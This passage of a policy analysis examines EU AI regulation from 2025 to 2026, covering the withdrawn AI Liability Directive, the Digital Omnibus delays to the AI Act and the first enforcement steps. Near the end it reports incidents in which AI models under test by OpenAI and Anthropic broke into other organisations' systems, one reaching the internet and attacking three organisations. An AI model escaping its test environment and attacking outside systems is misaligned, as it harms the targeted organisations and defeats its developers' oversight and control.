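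The timing supports these accounts. Vance attacked EU regulation in the morning and met von der Leyen on the sidelines of the summit, and by the evening the directive was on the list of proposals to be withdrawn. It may have been added shortly before publication. Table.Media's *Work program 2025* (2025) also called the withdrawal a surprise.

Tiemo Wölken, a German Social Democrat MEP, asked the Commission for its documents on the decision and pointed to the meeting with Vance. *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals* (Kroet, 2025) reports that he sued in July 2025 after the Commission failed to answer his requests. He called the suspected link "rumours" that the Commission could have cleared up. Wölken can fairly complain about a lack of transparency, but the Commission's failure to answer is not evidence of what the documents contain.

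But the directive was already in serious trouble. Agence Europe's *Directive on AI liability still a long way from achieving unanimity* describes a lively debate about it among MEPs on the internal market committee on 28 January, two weeks before the summit. Kosma Złotowski, the Polish conservative drafting the committee's opinion, said he rejected the text. Hahn said many of the people she had consulted wanted the Commission to withdraw it. Even Voss said he would consider dropping it if it brought no benefit to businesses, consumers or member states. National governments had shown little interest since 2022, according to Sasdelli's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*.

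Frattone accepts that American opposition may have influenced the Commission, but stresses that the proposal's prospects were poor before the summit. This seems right. Vance's speech is unlikely to have been the sole cause, and he attacked other EU laws by name but not this proposal. But the earlier difficulties do not fully explain the timing. The Commission had faced most of them for more than two years, and had updated the proposal only seven months before. It may have chosen to give up the proposal that week partly to please the US government. The Commission denies this, and the public evidence for it is circumstantial.

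Voss blamed the withdrawal on lobbying by large technology companies, many of which had opposed the directive because it could increase their exposure to liability, according to a law firm's note on Mondaq. The Commission could also have withdrawn the directive without any lobbying or American pressure, as part of the push for competitiveness it had set out in the Compass two weeks earlier. If so, the withdrawal is still evidence of a change in EU priorities, but Vance did not cause that change.

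### What the withdrawal changed

Withdrawing the AI Liability Directive did not change the AI Act, including its bans, duties, deadlines and maximum fines. The withdrawal ended a plan to strengthen the position of victims, but no one lost an existing right to compensation, because the directive had never become law. By the definition used here, then, the withdrawal did not soften any legal duty.

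Frattone explains that that plan would have given companies another reason to comply with the AI Act. It would have made claims easier, and courts can use the Act's requirements to judge whether a company was at fault.

Three days after von der Leyen promised to cut red tape, Virkkunen presented the withdrawal of the directive as a way to do so. But the directive would have required no regular reports, and companies would have had to hand over documents only when a court ordered it. So the Commission was, in practice, using "red tape" to mean more than paperwork. The withdrawal is better evidence of a softer approach than anything in the speech, though the EU had not yet passed the directive.

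The argument resumed in autumn 2026, after AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' systems. In a parliamentary debate on 22 October, Socialist and Green MEPs called for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, told the Commission to "stop scrapping rules to please" Donald Trump (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP, answered that the AI Act already gave the EU a full rulebook.

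Jozef Síkela, speaking for the Commission, said it had supported the directive but met "big reluctance by the Council", which represents the national governments. Soares (2026), in *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*, reports that he also said the AI Act and the revised Product Liability Directive covered some aspects of liability. In an interview shortly before, Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist who helped negotiate the AI Act, had argued that these laws were not enough, because the Act's fines can punish a company without compensating the people it harmed.

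## What the EU did to the AI Act afterwards

The EU first amended the AI Act in July 2026, more than seventeen months after the Paris speech. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, mainly postpones the duties for high-risk systems. It also adds a ban and gives the Commission more powers.

### From calls for a pause to a new law

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral AI, published an open letter asking the Commission to pause the main parts of the Act for two years. The European AI Champions Initiative, whose investment pledges von der Leyen had welcomed in Paris, organised the letter. The Commission publicly ruled out a pause. In September Mario Draghi said the high-risk rules should wait until the EU better understood their drawbacks.

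By November the European Commission had changed its mind about the high-risk rules. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), a proposal dated 19 November, tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of technical standards and set a latest possible start date for each group of systems. Parliament and the member states dropped the link to standards and made those latest dates the fixed start dates.

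Parliament and the Council also added measures that the Commission had not proposed. The proposal's title names two laws to amend, the AI Act and a regulation on aviation safety, but the final title adds the EU's Machinery Regulation. The ban on "nudification" apps was another late addition.

Parliament approved the text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports the Council's approval on 29 June. The Official Journal published the law on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It entered into force on 27 July, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to apply. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the postponement of those duties the most consequential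 change.

The preamble to the final text of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities and the arrangements for checking systems. This is a reasonable argument, because standards give companies a recognised way to prove that they comply. But the standards were optional, and companies could have complied without them, at a higher cost and with less certainty. Lawmakers chose to spare companies that cost, so people affected by high-risk systems will wait longer for protection.

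### Less paperwork

The changes that cut red tape in the ordinary sense mostly help smaller firms. The AI Act already let small and medium-sized companies supply simplified technical documentation, and the omnibus extends this to "small mid-caps", companies slightly too large to count as medium-sized. It also lets all small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked companies use a simplified quality management system, the set of internal procedures that a provider of high-risk AI must have. Previously, only very small firms could do so.

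Some of the relief applies to everyone. If a system's use is on the Act's high-risk list but its provider considers it exempt from the high-risk rules, the provider must still register it in an EU database, but with less information. Organisations that must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights can reuse parts of their data protection assessment.

For most breaches, the maximum fine for small mid-caps is now the lower of the Act's two limits, €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, instead of the higher. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million therefore faces a maximum of €3 million instead of €15 million. This slightly weakens enforcement, so it counts as softening the Act. The change does not apply to banned practices, for which these companies still face the higher maximum.

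### Later deadlines

The revised timetable is as follows:

| Part of the Act | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems, listed uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| National "sandboxes", where companies test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
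| Ban on "nudification" and AI-generated child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Fines for providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The delay is 16 months for the listed uses and 12 months for regulated products. Both delays count as softening under the definition used here, whatever the reason for them. The extra four months for marking AI-generated content are a much smaller concession, and they do not apply to providers that launched their systems on or after 2 August 2026.

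### Narrower duties

The omnibus also changes some companies' duty on AI literacy, which already applied when von der Leyen spoke in Paris. They previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff understood AI well enough. Under the new text, they must take measures to "support the development" of that understanding but need not guarantee any particular level.

Lawmakers also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", one of the tests for high-risk AI in regulated products. Under the new wording, software used only for convenience, user assistance or better performance does not count, so a maker of smart lifts would not face the high-risk duties for a feature that only shortens waiting times. A system still counts if its failure would endanger health or safety, so the change probably removes more doubtful cases than dangerous ones.

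Unlike with most other products, the AI Act's high-risk duties will no longer apply directly to AI safety components in machines. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation, with a level of protection "consistent" with the AI Act. These must apply by 2 August 2028, the same day as the duties for other products. If the Commission meets the deadline and copies the duties faithfully, the delay for machinery will be no longer than for toys or medical devices. If it is late or leaves something out, workers will have less protection than under the original Act.

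For those other products, the Commission must decide by August 2027 where existing product law gives equal or better protection. It can then limit the overlapping duties in the AI Act, provided that overall protection does not fall. The effect will depend on how strictly the Commission judges equivalence.

### New duties and powers

The ninth ban in the AI Act covers AI that produces child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A provider breaks the ban if it sells a system for this purpose, or if it lacks adequate safeguards and users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from the system without major technical changes. A general image generator can therefore stay on the market if its provider has effective filters and acts on reports of misuse. Users break the ban only if they set out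 to make the material.

The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, and violations carry the Act's highest maximum fines. It is a real addition to the law, but it addresses a different problem from the postponed duties and does not help people treated unfairly by hiring or credit systems.

Lawmakers also allowed fines for companies that fail to cooperate when someone else turns their AI into a high-risk system. The original provider must hand over documentation, explain known limitations and give technical access, unless it has clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

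The Commission's AI Office gains the most power. It alone now enforces the Act for most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot from the model's developer, and for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It can enter business premises in the EU, question staff, order companies to keep data, and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. National authorities can ask it to look into a case, and it must tell them within four months whether it will act. The law requires the office to have adequate resources but leaves the amount to the EU's normal budget process. If the office has too few staff, giving it sole responsibility for these systems could weaken enforcement.

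### What changes for a CV-screening tool

Software that ranks job applications, for example, is high-risk under the AI Act. The duties for it were due to start on 2 August 2026 but now start on 2 December 2027, 16 months later.

Most of the duties themselves did not change. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the changes marked, shows no amendments to the articles on managing risks, keeping logs, informing the employer, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, or the employer's own duties.

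Among the smaller changes, small mid-cap companies can now use the simplified documentation form, and the duty to train staff is looser. Providers of high-risk systems could already use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias when no other data would do. Employers that use these systems may now do the same, under the same strict conditions. That could help applicants by exposing discrimination, but more organisations may handle this data.

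The new date does more than delay the duties by 16 months, because the Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. If the company first sells its tool in March 2027, it would have had to comply immediately under the original timetable. Under the new one, it is exempt even after December 2027 as long as the design stays essentially the same, and it can keep selling new copies of that version. If the tool is meant for public authorities, the company must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed.

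So the delay will become a lasting exemption for some tools. The original Act already exempted systems sold before August 2026, and lawmakers extended this to products sold in the following 16 months. It is hard to say how many will benefit, because companies update software often and a big enough redesign triggers the full duties. In the meantime, an applicant rejected by an exempt tool can still rely on data protection and discrimination law, but the AI Act may never have required the company to keep the logs that would help to prove a case.

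### Reactions to the omnibus

In its press release on the June vote, the European Parliament said that the changes maintain the Act's "main provisions and risk-based approach". This is mostly right about the text of the law. The original eight bans, the list of high-risk uses and nearly all the duties for the CV tool survive. But provisions protect nobody until they apply, and Parliament said little about this in its description. More than a quarter of the MEPs who took part in the vote abstained.

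Trade unionists object most strongly to the treatment of machinery. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (Ståhl and Romani, 2026), written for the European Trade Union Confederation, describes a hypothetical forklift that does not brake because its AI fails to recognise a person, and that keeps no record of why. Ståhl and Romani blame the change on lobbying by parts of the machinery industry and argue that the AI Act already had ways to avoid duplicate checks.

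Their argument about duplication is good, because the omnibus itself refers to three articles in the original Act that let manufacturers fold AI checks into their existing procedures. They are also right that nobody yet knows exactly what the replacement rules will contain. Manufacturers can use standards written for the AI Act in the meantime, but as Ståhl and Romani say, a standard cannot create a protection that the law does not require. Their claim that the AI Act's obligations "no longer apply" to machinery is less accurate, because these obligations had never started to apply. Workers have lost a promised protection, and they may get an equivalent one by August 2028. The forklift's braking system would still be a safety component under the new definition.

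The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the omnibus from the opposite direction. She thinks that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are "more cosmetic than real", so the EU has only gained time. She puts the delay for listed uses at seventeen months, but the dates in the law give sixteen. Her view of how little the content changed is close to Parliament's, although she regrets what Parliament praises. That view fits the CV tool's list of duties well, but it fits less well for tools that the delay will permanently exempt, or for machinery, where the Commission has yet to write the rules.

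Many businesses wanted simplification to go faster. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) cites Politico's interviews with 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies. Richard Longden of the chemicals company INEOS said that the EU was "hardwired" to make rules but bad at removing them. Martynas Barysas of BusinessEurope, an employers' federation, complained that the work was "drowning in the inertia" of low-level talks. These complaints are about the whole simplification programme, which includes around a dozen omnibus bills on subjects from energy to agriculture. They are therefore weak evidence of what business thinks of the AI changes. Digital rights groups, on the other hand, say that the programme goes too far.

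### Enforcement against makers of general-purpose models

The omnibus kept the original enforcement date for general-purpose models, although the companies behind the 2025 letter had wanted that delayed too. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to inspect these models and fine their providers.

OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. In October the Commission asked both companies for information, including whether the attacks had affected anyone based in the EU. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) treated this as the first test of the new powers and reported that the AI Office was investigating. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin,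 2026) repeated Euronews' report of the investigation.

On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or slip to January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. As of 6 December, the Commission had announced no formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic and no fine.

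The Commission may also have a difficult case, because the AI Act exempts research and both incidents happened during tests. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the companies could still have failed to assess risks properly during internal research, but Stanciuc notes that legal experts had questioned in October whether the Act covers such research. If the Commission accepts the narrower reading, some of the most dangerous behaviour of advanced models could fall outside the law until the models are on the market.

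In February 2025, Carla Hustedt feared that the EU would stop taking implementation seriously. Four months of enforcement are too few to tell whether it has, but the early signs for general-purpose models do not support her fear. Because the rules for high-risk systems were postponed, nobody can test her fear there until December 2027 at the earliest.

### The 2026 State of the Union address

Von der Leyen returned to both halves of her Paris message on 16 September 2026, in her annual address to the European Parliament. She called the AI Act "a crucial piece to putting guardrails in place". The European Commission's summary of the address, *State of the Union 2026* (2026), quotes her as saying that without addressing AI's risks "we will never be able to unlock AI's possibilities". She had made a similar argument for safety in Paris.

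Her interest in the speed of AI development was new. She promised to bring the leading AI companies together to discuss how Europe could support their efforts to "pace the frontier", meaning to manage how fast the most advanced models become more capable. She also wanted to work with other countries on evaluating models and on early warning. This differs sharply from the Paris speech, in which she spoke of a global AI race. But she was offering to support voluntary efforts by industry, and the plan itself creates no legal duty.

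In her *State of the Union 2026 Address*, von der Leyen (2026) said that the EU was "doing our best" to cut red tape and that the member states now had to "step up". She said the Commission's 12 omnibus proposals were saving companies around €17 billion a year, and she proposed a pact against "gold-plating", which means adding national requirements when putting EU law into effect. She made the promise to cut red tape in a passage about the economy in general, whereas in Paris she had made it directly after defending the AI Act.

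Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, accused von der Leyen of inconsistency. The charge is fair for high-risk systems, because she praised the Act's guardrails seven weeks after the EU postponed many of them through a law her own Commission had proposed. It is weaker for the advanced models she was mainly worried about in September. Their providers' duties under the Act have applied since August 2025, and the omnibus left those duties in place.
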